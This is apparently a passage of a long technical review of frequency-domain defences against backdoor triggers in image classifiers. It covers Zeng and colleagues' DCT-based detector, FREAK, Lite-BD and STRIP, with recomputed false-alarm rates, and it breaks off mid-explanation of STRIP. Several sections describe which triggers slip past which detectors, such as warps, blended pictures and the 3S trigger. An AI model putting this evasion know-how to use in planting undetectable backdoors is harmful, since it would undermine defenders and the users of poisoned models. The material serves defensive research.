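d² = Σ |t(f)|² / S(f)

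The bars are needed because Fourier coefficients can be complex. If S(f) is proportional to 1/f², a pattern at frequency 16 has 16²/2² = 64 times the d² of a pattern with the same energy at frequency 2. With the steeper 1/f³ that Randono measured, the factor is 512.

The pattern's d² is 64 times as large at frequency 16 as at frequency 2, so its d is 8 times as large. If d is 0.5 at frequency 2, a detector with a false alarm rate of 1% finds the pattern in about 3% of the triggered images. At frequency 16, d is then 4, and the detector finds the pattern in about 95% of them.

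The formula also shows that the best evidence for the white square is at high frequencies, even though the square is mostly a low-frequency pattern. If a 4 by 4 square in the corner of a 32 by 32 image brightens every pixel it covers by the same amount, only about 8% of its energy is in coefficients with u or v of 16 or more, but under the 1/f² law these coefficients contribute about 63% of its d².

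Fageot, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Principled Design and Implementation of Steerable Detectors*, applied the same principle to finding a known shape in an image whose background follows a power law. For a 1/f² background, their best filter multiplies the shape's spectrum by f². They report that accounting for the background greatly improved detection in practice.

### What the calculation assumes

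According to *Pattern theory*, any filter that ignores average brightness produces output with heavier tails than a Gaussian when applied to real photographs. Most parts of a picture vary little and a few contain very strong edges, so clean images produce extreme scores more often than the calculation predicts. This matters most at the low false alarm rates a defender needs. The exponent also varies from picture to picture, so a threshold that suits the average photograph will be too strict for some and too loose for others.

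The formula also treats every part of the image alike. *Medical Image Quality Metrics for Foveated Model Observers* (Lago, Abbey and Eckstein, 2021) calculates visibility from a spectrum only where the variation does not depend on location. Photographs almost meet this condition, but the sky is usually at the top. Randono found that the Fourier coefficients of photographs are approximately uncorrelated, which supports the formula, although uncorrelated coefficients of non-Gaussian images can still depend on one another.

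The most unrealistic assumption is that the defender knows the pattern. Even a defender who knew the trigger was a white 4 by 4 pixel square would have to try 29 × 29 = 841 positions in a 32 by 32 image. Schutz points out that every extra possibility tested is another chance of a false alarm. If the test for each position wrongly flagged one clean image in 10,000, the 841 tests together could wrongly flag up to about 8% of clean images.

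A defender who doesn't know the pattern can only check for too much high-frequency power, for instance by adding up x(f)²/S(f) over the n highest-frequency coefficients. For clean Gaussian images, each term has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, so the sum has a standard deviation of √(2n). A pattern confined to these frequencies raises the sum by d² on average. In a 32 by 32 image, 768 coefficients have u or v of 16 or more, which gives a standard deviation of about 39. A pattern with a d of 4 raises the sum by only 16, or 0.4 standard deviations, so this check does little better than guessing, even though a defender who knew the pattern would detect it nearly every time.

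A classifier that learns from examples what triggers tend to look like, such as the one Zeng and colleagues built, should do better than this without needing the exact pattern. It could also do better than the Gaussian formula suggests, because photographs have regularities, such as long continuous edges, that a power spectrum does not record.

### High frequencies in clean images

Texture is the most common source of high frequencies in clean images. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* gives the example of tree pictures, which have most of their power at low frequencies when trunks dominate and more at high frequencies when they are full of leaves. Gravel, fur, fences and printed text also add power at high frequencies.

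Sensor noise changes from pixel to pixel, so it also adds high-frequency power. White noise, in which every pixel varies independently, has the same power at every frequency, and *Fourier analysis of signal dependent noise images* mentions that noise whose strength depends on the image's brightness behaves similarly. Such noise sets a minimum level of power across the spectrum and can hide a trigger. Suppose clean photographs have a power of 6,400 at frequency 2 and 100 at frequency 16, the same ratio of 64 as before. Noise with a standard deviation of 10 grey levels adds 100 to both, and the ratio falls to 6,500/200, or about 33.

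Resizing a picture can strengthen or weaken its high frequencies. Shrinking it to half its width moves its details closer together, so a texture that repeated every eight pixels now repeats every four. Smooth enlargement leaves the highest frequencies almost empty, while enlargement by copying pixels leaves the same kind of staircase as in a GAN. A frequency detector can therefore flag a clean picture from a GAN. Cropping and framing also affect the spectrum. Randono removed pictures with black or white bars along their borders before measuring it, because the edge of a bar leaves its own trace.

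JPEG compression mostly removes high frequencies. It cuts the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, computes the DCT of each block, and rounds every coefficient to a multiple of a step size, which is usually larger for high frequencies, where people notice errors less. With a step of 60, a faint trigger that raises a coefficient from 0 to 10 disappears because 10 rounds to 0, while a strong patch that raises it to 106 survives because 106 rounds to 120. Heavy compression also adds visible edges between the blocks, at every eighth pixel.

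If the attacker adds a trigger to a compressed photograph and saves the result without further loss, the trigger stands out against an unusually clean background. Compressing the image again may remove a faint trigger from the spectrum, but the trigger may then also fail to activate the backdoor. The defender should estimate S(f) from clean images with the same history of cameras, resizing and compression as the images under inspection. Otherwise, a detector may flag a new camera or a different JPEG setting as a trigger.

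## A classifier trained on image frequencies

Adding up an image's high-frequency power is a poor way to find an unknown trigger, but a classifier can learn what to look for from examples. Zeng and colleagues damaged clean images in ways that resemble common kinds of trigger, then trained a classifier to tell the damaged images from clean ones by their frequencies.

### Five stand-ins for an unknown trigger

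The defender builds the detector in four steps.

1. Collect clean images. For CIFAR-10, Zeng and colleagues used all 50,000 training images.
2. Make an equal number of disturbed images from them. There are five kinds of disturbance: a white rectangle of random size in a random place, a rectangle of random size, place and colour, Gaussian noise, a shadow of random shape, and a faint copy of another image from the same dataset.
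3. Apply the discrete cosine transform to every image. The result has as many coefficients as the image has pixel values, which is 3,072 for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels.
4. Train a classifier on these coefficients, with the labels "clean" and "disturbed".

For each training image the classifier gives a probability p that the image is disturbed, and training minimises the average of

−y · log p − (1 − y) · log(1 − p)

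where y is 1 for a disturbed image and 0 for a clean one. If the image is disturbed, p = 0.9 costs 0.11 and p = 0.1 costs 2.30. In use, the detector transforms the new image and flags it if "disturbed" gets the higher score.

Since half of the training images are disturbed, the best possible output is p = q/(q + c), where c is how probable the spectrum is among clean images and q is how probable it is among disturbed ones. Schutz recommends the same comparison for gravitational waves, except that q here covers a large family of random disturbances instead of one known signal. A trigger therefore gets a high score if it makes an image look more like the disturbed examples than the clean ones. The rectangles stand in for patches, and the noise and the faint copies plausibly stand in for triggers that cover the whole picture, but none of the five kinds of disturbance resembles a warp.

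None of the triggers in the tests appeared in the training set, and Zeng and colleagues note that the training disturbances differ from them in shape and value. But one of the disturbances, a white rectangle of random size and position, closely resembles one of the triggers, a white square in the corner. The defender therefore needs a fairly good idea of what triggers tend to be like, even without knowing the specific trigger.

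### Why it needs neither the trigger nor the model

None of the four steps uses the model under attack. The detector therefore gives an image the same score whether the attacker poisoned the training data or edited the weights, and one detector can protect several models that take the same kind of image. It doesn't use class labels either, so the correct labels in a clean-label attack don't help the attack evade detection. The detector scores each image separately, so the poisoning rate doesn't affect its detection rate. In a class average, by contrast, a trigger disappears if too few images carry it.

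*Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared the requirements of six earlier detectors for incoming images. Zeng and colleagues' detector was the only one that needed no access to the inside of the model and made no assumption about the type of trigger, though it did need clean data.

Because the detector does not use the model, it cannot check whether a disturbance affects the model's predictions. It gives a harmless sticker on a stop sign the same score as one that activates a backdoor if the two look alike. SentiNet would tell them apart by pasting each onto other images and observing the model's predictions.

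### How large the network has to be

For photographs 224 pixels wide, Zeng and colleagues used a linear classifier, which multiplies each of the 150,528 coefficients by a weight and adds up the results. For images 32 pixels wide, they needed a small convolutional network. It has six layers of 3 by 3 filters that slide over the table of coefficients. The first two layers have 32 filters each, the next two have 64 each and the last two have 128 each. After every second layer, the network keeps only the largest value in each 2 by 2 block. A final layer turns the remaining 2,048 numbers into the two scores.

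They attribute the difference to the number of high-frequency coefficients. An image 224 pixels wide has 49 times as many coefficients as one 32 pixels wide, so a trigger's traces show up in more places. When they resized photographs of public figures to ten widths between 32 and 224 pixels, the linear classifier gave satisfactory results above about 160 pixels.

They tried eight architectures on CIFAR-10. The table gives the detection rates for the white square from BadNets and for a trigger that changes a few scattered pixels. The last column is the false positive rate F, calculated from the accuracies they report as F = 1 + D − 2A, where D is the detection rate, A is the accuracy, and half of the test set is clean.

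| Detector | Weights | Accuracy in training | White square detected | Scattered pixels detected | Implied false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 6,146 | 83.35% | 28.41% | 50.00% | 20.7% |
| One hidden layer | 393,602 | 88.23% | 21.89% | 23.50% | 12.3% |
| Three convolutional layers, up to 32 filters | 10,214 | 95.55% | 72.85% | 47.03% | 5.6% |
| Three, up to 64 filters | 31,862 | 97.15% | 71.72% | 14.61% | 3.2% |
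| Three, up to 128 filters | 109,718 | 98.36% | 75.44% | 97.80% | 2.9% |
| Four, up to 128 filters | 245,014 | 98.44% | 78.18% | 93.43% | 2.9% |
| Five, up to 128 filters | 278,870 | 98.58% | 77.33% | 82.56% | 2.8% |
| Six, up to 128 filters | 292,002 | 98.64% | 90.50% | 100% | 2.3% |

The linear classifier was close to guessing on the white square, since it flagged 28.41% of the images with the trigger and about 21% of the clean ones. All eight architectures detected more than 99% of the images with the other four triggers in this comparison (a watermark, a second square patch, a natural object and faint noise). The extra layers improved detection only for the two triggers that change very few pixels.

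The choice of architecture affected accuracy on the clean and disturbed training images less than it affected detection of the triggers. Adding a sixth layer raised training accuracy by 0.06 percentage points, but it raised the detection rate by 13 points for the white square and 17 points for the scattered pixels. A defender with no real triggers to test on would have had little reason to prefer six layers. Zeng and colleagues chose the six-layer network because it was the only one that did well against all the attacks they evaluated, so the test triggers influenced the choice of architecture, though not the training data. The detection rates for scattered pixels also vary erratically from row to row, which suggests that retraining the same network could give quite different results.

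### Detection rates and implied false alarms

Zeng and colleagues tested the detector on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs with seven triggers each, and on photographs of public figures (PubFig) with six. The average detection rate over these twenty tests was 98.50%. As a control, they trained detectors on the raw pixels of the same images.

| Dataset | Average detection rate, frequencies | Lowest detection rate, frequencies | Implied false alarm rate, frequencies | Average detection rate, pixels | Implied false alarm rate, pixels |
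|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 90.50% | 2.3% | 26.3% | 1.9% |
| German traffic signs | 98.1% | 92.55% | 12.1% | 36.4% | 6% to 20% |
| PubFig | 99.5% | 96.94% | 1.4% | 79.1% | about 67% |

For the white square on German traffic signs, A is 90.23% and D is 92.55%, so F = 1 + 0.9255 − 1.8046 = 0.121. Such figures can be checked against the other triggers, because one detector tested on one set of clean images can have only one false alarm rate, so every trigger should give the same F. On CIFAR-10 all seven triggers give 2.28% to 2.30%, and on the traffic signs all seven give about 12.1%. On PubFig five of the six triggers give about 1.4%, which is 20 of the 1,384 clean photographs. The exception is the artificial smile made by a generative adversarial network, whose accuracy of 93.96% implies 12.1%. That test may have used other clean photographs, or the accuracy may be a misprint,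 since the same pair of figures (93.96% and 100%) appears for the watermark on the traffic signs.

The average of 98.50% doesn't show that the detector flagged clean traffic signs five times as often as clean CIFAR-10 images, though it found triggers about equally well in both datasets. These figures are also for only one threshold, which suits a setting where half of all images carry a trigger. A defender who expects few triggers would raise the threshold, but the published results don't show how many triggers the detector would then still find.

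The white square had the lowest detection rate on all three datasets, although it is one of the easiest triggers for a person to see. The classifier detected the faint noise, which people can hardly see, 99.99% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 100% of the time on the traffic signs. Small patches have little high-frequency energy in total because they change few pixels, while noise changes nearly all of them. Abbasi and colleagues describe frequency analysis as one approach to defending against blended and invisible triggers, because those leave little to find in the pixels. The results for faint noise support this approach.

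### What the pixel control shows

On CIFAR-10, the detector trained on raw pixels flagged 1.38% of the images with a white square and none of those with scattered pixels. It flagged 1.9% of the clean images, so adding a white square made an image slightly less likely to be flagged. It did best on the watermark, flagging 72.19% of the images that had one. On PubFig, the pixel detector's average detection rate was 79.1%, but it also flagged two-thirds of the clean photographs. Zeng and colleagues also noticed this problem, from the detector's low accuracies.

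The coefficients and the pixels contain the same information, because the transform can be reversed exactly, but they differ in how easily a particular network learns to use it. A convolutional network's filters combine neighbouring values. Neighbouring pixels are parts of the same object, and a network trained on them may have learned to recognise the rectangles and shadows in its training images. Neighbouring coefficients represent similar frequencies, so a filter can respond to unusual strength in a band of frequencies whatever the disturbance looked like in the image.

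Even this explanation fails for the linear classifier. Each DCT coefficient is a weighted sum of pixels, so any linear rule on signed coefficients has an exact equivalent on pixels. If the PubFig control used the same linear classifier, its 67% false alarm rate must come from the training or from a nonlinear step, such as taking the absolute value of each coefficient before classification. With more than 300,000 weights and only 22,140 training images, many different linear rules fit the training set perfectly, and the scaling of the inputs can affect which one the training finds. The control does show that the transform helped with this training recipe, but a better-trained pixel detector might narrow the gap.

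### Moving the detector to other images

All these results are for a defender who has a large set of clean images similar to the ones being inspected. Someone who wants to clean a suspect training set may not have such images. If they used the suspect images as the clean examples, the detector could learn to classify images with the trigger as clean. Zeng and colleagues therefore tested whether a detector trained on one public dataset works on another.

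They applied the detectors to two new datasets, the German traffic signs and TSRD, a collection of about 4,000 images of Chinese traffic signs. They also tuned each detector by training it further on 200 images, 100 clean ones from the new dataset and 100 disturbed versions of them. They reasoned that a defender can usually get 100 clean images.

| Trained on | Tested on | Tuned | Lowest detection rate | Implied false alarm rate |
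|---|---|---|---|---|
| German signs | German signs | No | 92.55% (white square) | 12.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | German signs | No | 96.18% (blended cat) | 63.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | German signs | Yes | 45.67% (blended cat) | about 17% |
| German signs | Chinese signs | No | 86.83% (white square) | 70.9% |
| German signs | Chinese signs | Yes | 87.10% (white square) | 33.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Chinese signs | No | 86.41% (blended cat) | 75.7% |
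| CIFAR-10 | Chinese signs | Yes | 83.98% (natural object) | 24.8% |
| CIFAR-10 and German signs | Chinese signs | No | 89.68% (blended cat) | 61.3% |
| CIFAR-10 and German signs | Chinese signs | Yes | 89.80% (white square) | 29.2% |

Without tuning, the CIFAR-10 detector found 99.61% of the white squares on German signs, more than the detector trained on German signs did. But it also flagged 63% of the clean signs, evidently because it treated many normal features of the new photographs as disturbances. Even between two collections of traffic signs, the false alarm rate was 71%. This fits the earlier warning that a detector can mistake a new camera or a different way of resizing for a trigger.

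Tuning cut the false alarm rate on the German signs from 63% to about 17%, judging by six of the seven triggers. The accuracy for the seventh, the natural object, implies a rate of 9%, which cannot be right if the clean images were the same. Detection remained above 95% for every trigger except the blended cartoon cat, for which it fell from 96.18% to 45.67%. Overall accuracy for this trigger was 64.49%, slightly lower than before tuning.

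Zeng and colleagues attribute the fall to the large difference between the two datasets, and note that it did not happen on the Chinese signs, where the tuned detectors caught at least 92% of the blended images. Another possible reason is the small number of examples. If the 100 disturbed images were divided evenly among the five disturbances, only about 20 showed blending. With so few examples, a detector that learns to ignore the natural roughness of traffic-sign photographs may also start to ignore a faint blended picture. The detection rate before tuning was also high partly because the detectors flagged images indiscriminately.

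They also suspected that a detector transfers better with a larger training set, and took the results for the combined training set as confirmation. Before tuning, the combined set reduced false alarms to 61%, from 71% and 76%. After tuning, however, the detector trained on CIFAR-10 alone had fewer false alarms (24.8% against 29.2%) and about the same average accuracy. So a larger training set seems to help mainly when the defender has no images for tuning.

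The conclusion that a defender can detect attacks effectively without the original training data is too optimistic. On the Chinese signs, the best tuned detector still flagged a quarter of the clean images, which would be far too many in most systems. One hundred clean images are also too few to confirm that a detector is good enough. Even a detector that flags none of them could have a false alarm rate of almost 3%, because at a 3% rate the chance of no false alarms in 100 images is about 5% (0.97¹⁰⁰).

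### Retests and a Fourier version

Other researchers have since used frequency detectors for comparison, though not always in the original form. *MDTD* (2023) reports adding Gaussian noise and the trigger itself to clean images, then training a detector on them. Because this detector was trained on the trigger, its results cannot show whether the method finds unknown triggers. *MDTD* also objects that the method takes a lot of computation because it needs the entire training set. Training a network this small takes a moderate amount of computation, and the defender does it only once for each kind of image. Finding tens of thousands of images that are certainly clean is probably harder.

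The retest in *3S-Attack* (2025) covers newer triggers, on German traffic signs and on photographs of animals 128 pixels wide.

| Images | German signs flagged | Animals flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.46% | 0% |
| White square | 100% | 99.08% |
| Fewer colours (BppAttack) | 98.87% | 99.44% |
| Pattern that varies between images (ISSBA) | 100% | 99.16% |
| Changed central frequencies (FIBA) | 99.98% | 98.76% |
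| Warp (WaNet) | 6.11% | 4.36% |
| The paper's own trigger (3S) | 1.46% | 0.98% |

The first row assumes that the paper's figures for clean images, 98.54% and 100%, are the shares that the detector correctly passed. If so, on the German signs the detector flagged images with the paper's own trigger exactly as often as clean ones. That trigger changes only 1% to 5% of the frequency coefficients, with no regular pattern. The detector flagged warped images hardly more often. The paper attributes these results to both triggers having different frequency characteristics from those in the detector's training set.

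These results add to the evidence for the detector, because three of the triggers it caught are newer and subtler than most of those Zeng and colleagues tested. The false alarm rate on German signs is also much lower than their 12.1%. But *3S-Attack* describes the detector's training examples as images with known trigger patterns, not random disturbances. It mentions that the detector caught some types of trigger it hadn't seen in training, but the table doesn't show which ones. A paper that introduces a new attack also benefits if a detector looks strong against older attacks and fails only against the new one.

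A frequency detector did worse than Cognitive Distillation, Huang and colleagues' method, in tests that included warps and a smooth pattern designed by Zeng and colleagues. Zeng and colleagues' own detector needs retraining to catch the smooth pattern.

*Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (2026) tests a simpler detector, a linear classifier on the logarithm of the strength of each Fourier frequency. The strengths don't record the positions of the waves, so the detector depends less on where in the image a pattern lies. It did poorly on one attack adapted to survive compression, even though its training set included that attack. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of clean images that pass, was 58.7%. This means the detection rate was only 17.4 percentage points higher than the false alarm rate. For the white square on CIFAR-10, the difference was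 88.2 points with Zeng and colleagues' six-layer network and 7.7 points with their linear classifier.

Against a different attack, which adds a regular grid-like pattern, the Fourier detector worked better when trained on the same pattern, especially a coarse one. A detector trained on a finer pattern did less well on the coarse one and was close to guessing on the attack adapted to compression. *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* cautions that the poor transfer of one linear detector doesn't prove that an attack can resist every frequency detector. The CIFAR-10 ablation gives good reason for this caution, since adding convolutional layers turned a detector that was nearly guessing into one that caught nine in ten white squares.

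## Testing which frequencies the model relies on

Zeng and colleagues' classifier can detect odd frequencies in an image, but it can't show whether the model under attack uses them. A defender with access to the model can test this directly. The test should not flag a photo of a dog behind a wire fence if the model doesn't use the fence's fine mesh, but it may flag a trigger with a fairly ordinary spectrum if the model relies on the trigger more than on the rest of the picture.

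### How a network learns a trigger's frequencies

This kind of test works only if a backdoored model uses different frequencies for triggered images than for clean ones. In *Rethinking CNN's Generalization to Backdoor Attack from Frequency Domain*, Rao, Wang and Liu (2024) looked for such a difference during training. They used two visible triggers, the BadNets patch and a pattern that varies from image to image (IAD), and two that are hard to see, the WaNet warp and a hidden text string (ISSBA).

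The researchers used the discrete cosine transform to extract a low-frequency part and a high-frequency part from each image. The low part contained the coefficients below a third of the maximum frequency in both directions, about a ninth of the total. The high part contained those above a third in both directions, about four ninths. They then trained networks on images rebuilt from only one part.

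Networks trained on the high-frequency part memorised the clean training images but did poorly on new ones. But they learned the triggers quickly and also responded to them in new images. Networks trained on the low-frequency part did well on clean images and learned the visible triggers, but had difficulty with the invisible ones.

Rao and colleagues explain this by the order in which networks learn. The label of an ordinary photograph depends mostly on broad shapes, so a network learns low frequencies first and fine detail later. If an attacker labels a frog as a truck, the broad shapes no longer match the label, and low frequencies lose their advantage. The trigger changes the frequencies of all the poisoned images in a similar way, so the network learns to associate that change with the label. This explanation fits dirty-label attacks but does not directly apply to clean-label attacks,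 where the broad shapes do match the label.

A further experiment used random noise as the trigger. At high frequencies, an intensity of 0.06 was enough for a high attack success rate. At low frequencies, even an intensity of 0.8 gave a lower success rate. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which a known pattern also had to be stronger at low frequencies to stand out. If the split was the same as before, the high part had four times as many coefficients, so noise of the same intensity had four times the energy there. Since energy grows with the square of intensity, that would account for a factor of two in intensity, but the measured factor is at least 13.

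The evidence consists mostly of training curves for a few triggers on small images. Rao and colleagues trained a new network for each version of the images, so their results show which frequencies are enough to learn a trigger. A network given all the frequencies might use others, and a detector has to find out which ones it uses. Rao and colleagues did not build a detector, and they call their discussion of defences "a bit inadequate".

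### FREAK: finding the most sensitive frequencies

Hammoud, Bibi and colleagues (2023), in *Don't FREAK Out*, measured which frequencies a trained model is sensitive to. Their detector, FREAK, works like the Grad-CAM heat maps that SentiNet uses, but marks frequencies instead of areas of the image. It needs the model's gradients and 160 clean images.

The Fourier transform describes each wave in an image by its strength, or magnitude A(u,v), and its position, or phase φ(u,v). FREAK keeps the phases fixed and calculates how much the score of the predicted class would change if each magnitude increased slightly. For an image of N by N pixels, the chain rule gives, up to a constant factor,

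∂f/∂A(u,v) = Σₓ Σᵧ ∂f/∂I(x,y) · cos[2π(ux + vy)/N + φ(u,v)]

Here f is the top logit, the model's highest score before it converts scores to probabilities, and I(x,y) is the brightness of the pixel at (x,y). The cosine is the wave, positioned as it is in this image. The derivative is large if strengthening the wave would brighten pixels where more brightness raises the score and darken pixels where it lowers the score.

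The detector then takes five steps.

1. It marks the 5,000 frequencies with the largest derivatives. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 frequencies per colour channel, so this is about a tenth of one channel.
2. It averages the maps of marked frequencies for 32 clean images to get a reference map.
3. It adds up the marks within squares of 12 by 12 frequencies, both in the reference map and in the map of the image under inspection. Two images with marks in nearly the same places therefore get similar totals.
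4. It calculates the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of totals.
5. It compares this distance with those of 128 other clean images and flags the image if the distance is too unusual.

The Wasserstein distance is the least effort needed to turn one distribution into another, where effort is the amount moved times how far it moves. Suppose 60% of the reference marks are at low frequencies, 30% at middle ones and 10% at high ones. If an image has 50%, 40% and 10%, matching it requires moving 10% of the marks one step, from low to middle, so the distance is 0.1. If an image has 10%, 30% and 60%, matching it requires moving 50% of the marks two steps, from low to high, so the distance is 1.0.

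FREAK fits a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ to the 128 clean distances. The log-likelihood of a distance d under this distribution is a constant minus z²/2, where z = (d − μ)/σ. FREAK flags a new image if its log-likelihood is more than α standard deviations from the average for the clean images, with α = 1 in the main tests.

If the clean distances followed a normal distribution, z² would have a mean of 1 and a variance of 2. The detector would then flag an image when z² exceeded 1 + √2, or when its distance was more than 1.55 standard deviations from the mean, which would include about 12% of clean images. The measured false alarm rates on ImageNet were between 1.4% and 5.3%, so the distances were probably not normal. A few clean images with extreme distances would explain the lower rates, because they spread out the log-likelihoods and so loosen the threshold.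 A defender therefore can't predict the false alarm rate from α and has to measure it on additional clean images.

### What FREAK detects and what it misses

Hammoud and colleagues tested seven attacks on ImageNet, each with its own backdoored ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network. The first three attacks in the table change an image's frequencies directly.

| Trigger | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
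|---|---|---|
| Changes at the network's most sensitive frequencies (CYO) | 99.25% | 1.56% |
| Changes at middle and high frequencies (FTrojan) | 100% | 1.39% |
| Low frequencies mixed with another image's (FIBA) | 90.15% | 5.31% |
| Patch (BadNets) | 96.60% | 2.73% |
| Wave-like stripes (SIG) | 84.51% | 4.74% |
| Blended picture (Blend) | 9.11% | 3.91% |
| Warp (WaNet) | 2.34% | 1.95% |

The false alarm rate varies because FREAK, unlike Zeng and colleagues' classifier, depends on the model, and each row has a different one.

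FIBA is harder to detect than the other two frequency attacks because it changes low frequencies, which the model also uses for clean images. Raising α to 4 reduced the false alarm rate for FIBA to 1.25%, but reduced the detection rate to 65%. For FTrojan, the detection rate remained at 100%. Results were similar with a larger network, ResNet-34, and changed little with the number of clean images. FREAK can also miss high-frequency triggers. *Checkerboard* (2026) reports that it found only 49.05% of images with a faint high-frequency trigger on CIFAR-10.

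FREAK flags warped images hardly more often than clean ones. Hammoud and colleagues give no specific reason, but FREAK's use of magnitudes probably explains it. Shifting a whole image sideways, with pixels that leave one edge returning at the other, changes only the phases of its waves. A smooth warp shifts each small area by a slightly different amount, so it also affects mainly the phases. A model could recognise the displaced edges without becoming sensitive to unusual magnitudes. A blended picture may escape detection because its spectrum resembles that of other pictures, so the model can recognise it by the same frequencies it uses for clean images.

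The number of test images is also unclear. The paper gives 5,000 triggered and 5,000 clean images, which would make every rate a multiple of 0.02%, but 1.95%, 2.73% and 3.91% are not. Those three rates match 5, 7 and 10 images out of 256, and the warp's detection rate of 2.34% matches 6. If the test used 256 images of each kind, FREAK flagged six warped images and five clean ones.

Hammoud and colleagues also give two poisoning rates, 5% in their general description of the experiments and 10% in the part on frequency attacks. The discrepancy matters little for the three frequency attacks, because they chose settings with which each attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. They give no success rates for the other four attacks. If the model learned the warp poorly, its predictions for many warped images would not depend on the trigger, and FREAK would not be expected to flag those images.

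### Removing the frequencies instead

A derivative measures the effect of a small change, but a trigger can be so strong that no small change affects the prediction. So the defender can also remove some frequencies and check whether the prediction changes. To clean images, Hammoud and colleagues set the most sensitive frequencies to zero and used a second network to reconstruct them.

On CIFAR-10, removing a quarter of the frequencies cut the attack success rate from 96.54% to 14.55% for FIBA, from 100% to 0.85% for FTrojan and from 100% to 7.03% for CYO. Accuracy on clean images fell by 0.9 to 2.5 percentage points. The method did much worse on ImageNet, and the researchers concluded that it might not scale to large images.

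They report a better balance between accuracy and attack success than nine other cleaning methods, including blurring and JPEG compression. But all 27 attack success rates for those methods are multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests each test used only 14 triggered images.

### Lite-BD: one frequency band at a time

*Lite-BD* (Miah and Bi, 2026) removes frequencies from an image and treats a change in the model's predicted label as evidence of a trigger. It needs no clean images and no access to the model beyond the predicted label.

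1. The defender records the model's label for the original image.
2. The defender shrinks the image by a random factor and enlarges it again with a pretrained super-resolution network, which fills in plausible detail. If the model now gives a different label, the defender keeps the restored image and stops.
3. Otherwise, the defender takes the Fourier transform of the restored image and divides the frequencies into n bands, which form rings of equal width around the lowest frequency. The defender removes one band at a time, converts the result back into an image and asks the model for a label.
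4. If removing a band changes the label, the defender sharpens that version and uses it. If several bands do so, the defender chooses the highest, because losing fine detail harms the picture least. If none does, the defender treats the original image as clean and uses it unchanged.

This takes two queries when resizing changes the label and n + 2 otherwise. The paper doesn't state n, but ten bands would need 12 queries. An image counts as clean only after all n + 2 queries, so most images need the full number in a system where triggers are rare. Miah and Bi nevertheless measured their main version as 34 times faster on CIFAR-10 than ZIP and about 123 times faster than SampDetox, two methods that restore images with diffusion models.

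On CIFAR-10, the method cut the average attack success rate over ten attacks from 99.9% to 7.2%. The rate was 29.4% with SampDetox and 40.4% with ZIP. A separate test on 1,000 random images per attack measured how much each stage contributed. The table gives the attack success rates for six of the nine attacks in that test.

| Trigger | No defence | Resizing only | Band removal only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
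| Patch (BadNets) | 100% | 4.0% | 98.2% | 1.7% |
| Blended picture | 99.9% | 3.8% | 84.2% | 1.4% |
| Warp (WaNet) | 100% | 6.6% | 98.2% | 4.3% |
| Fewer colours (BppAttack) | 100% | 2.4% | 98.7% | 1.2% |
| Wave-like stripes (SIG) | 99.9% | 95.3% | 3.2% | 22.6% |
| Smooth pattern (LF) | 99.7% | 94.4% | 21.1% | 11.1% |

Most of the detection comes from resizing. Band removal makes a large difference only for the stripes and the smooth pattern, the two triggers that still work after resizing. Band removal detects the smooth pattern most of the time without prior examples of it, unlike Zeng and colleagues' classifier.

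A wave trigger has nearly all its energy in one or two frequency bands, so removing those bands removes the trigger. A patch trigger contains many frequencies. In the extreme case, an attack that brightens a single pixel by 200 grey levels adds the same energy at every frequency. Removing a tenth of the frequencies still leaves that pixel 180 levels brighter than before the attack, with faint ripples around it. Rao and colleagues found that a visible trigger still worked when they kept only the low-frequency or only the high-frequency part of the change it makes to the image, so a model is likely to recognise what remains of a patch.

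Miah and Bi attribute the result for the stripes to high frequencies spread over the image. This is hard to reconcile with their own test. Shrinking an image removes its highest frequencies, yet the stripes still worked 95.3% of the time after resizing, so they were probably fairly broad. Using both stages also worked less well against the stripes than band removal alone, perhaps because the super-resolution network altered them before the filtering.

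### The cost to clean images

*Lite-BD* doesn't report a false alarm rate, but we can calculate a lower limit from the accuracy on clean images. The defender uses the original image unless a label changed during the defence. Every clean image that the model classified correctly before the defence and wrongly afterwards therefore caused a false alarm. For the patch on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 95.0% to 86.5%, so the false alarm rate was at least 8.5%. The true rate could be higher, since some label changes may have corrected mistakes or replaced one wrong label with another.

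Accuracy fell further in other tests. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of clothing, average accuracy fell from 93.7% to 73.4%, which implies a false alarm rate of at least 20.3%. On German traffic signs, accuracy for the model with the warp backdoor fell from 94.9% to 61.3%, which implies a rate of at least 33.6%. A second version with a different super-resolution network lost 14 and 20 points in the same two tests. Miah and Bi describe the effect on clean images as minimal, but few of these results fit that description. The patch on traffic signs also still worked 54.4% of the time after the defence was applied, down from 93.7%.

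Testing more bands raises the false alarm rate, because each test is another chance for a clean image's label to change. If removing any one band changed the label of 2% of clean images, independently of the other bands, testing ten bands would flag 18% of them. Removing the lowest band is particularly risky, since it contains the broad shapes that the model needs to recognise ordinary objects. A defender with some clean images could measure how often removing each band changes their labels, and ignore the bands where this happens often. That should reduce false alarms, but it would also let through triggers that lie mostly in those bands.

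## Disturbing the image and watching the prediction

Removing a frequency band, masking pixels and dropping tiles are all ways to disturb an image and check whether the model's prediction changes. The widely used detectors STRIP, SCALE-UP and TeCo also do this, but without looking for a particular region or frequency.

An ordinary prediction usually depends on much of the image, so it becomes less certain as the damage to the image grows. A triggered prediction depends mostly on the trigger, so it survives until the damage disables the trigger, however bad the rest of the image looks. STRIP and SCALE-UP therefore flag images whose predictions are unusually stable. TeCo applies many kinds of damage and flags images whose predictions withstand some kinds well and others badly.

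### STRIP: overlaying other images

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) blends the incoming image with other images. The detector needs the model's probabilities for all classes and a small set of clean images.

1. The defender draws N clean images at random and blends each one with the incoming image. In most tests N was 100.
2. The model gives class probabilities for every blend.
3. The defender calculates the average entropy, H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ · log₂ yₙᵢ, where yₙᵢ is the probability of class i for blend n.
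4. The detector flags the image if H is at or below a threshold.

Entropy measures how uncertain the model's prediction is. It is 0 if one class has a probability of 1, and log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 if ten classes are equally likely. The following invented example has three classes and two overlays.

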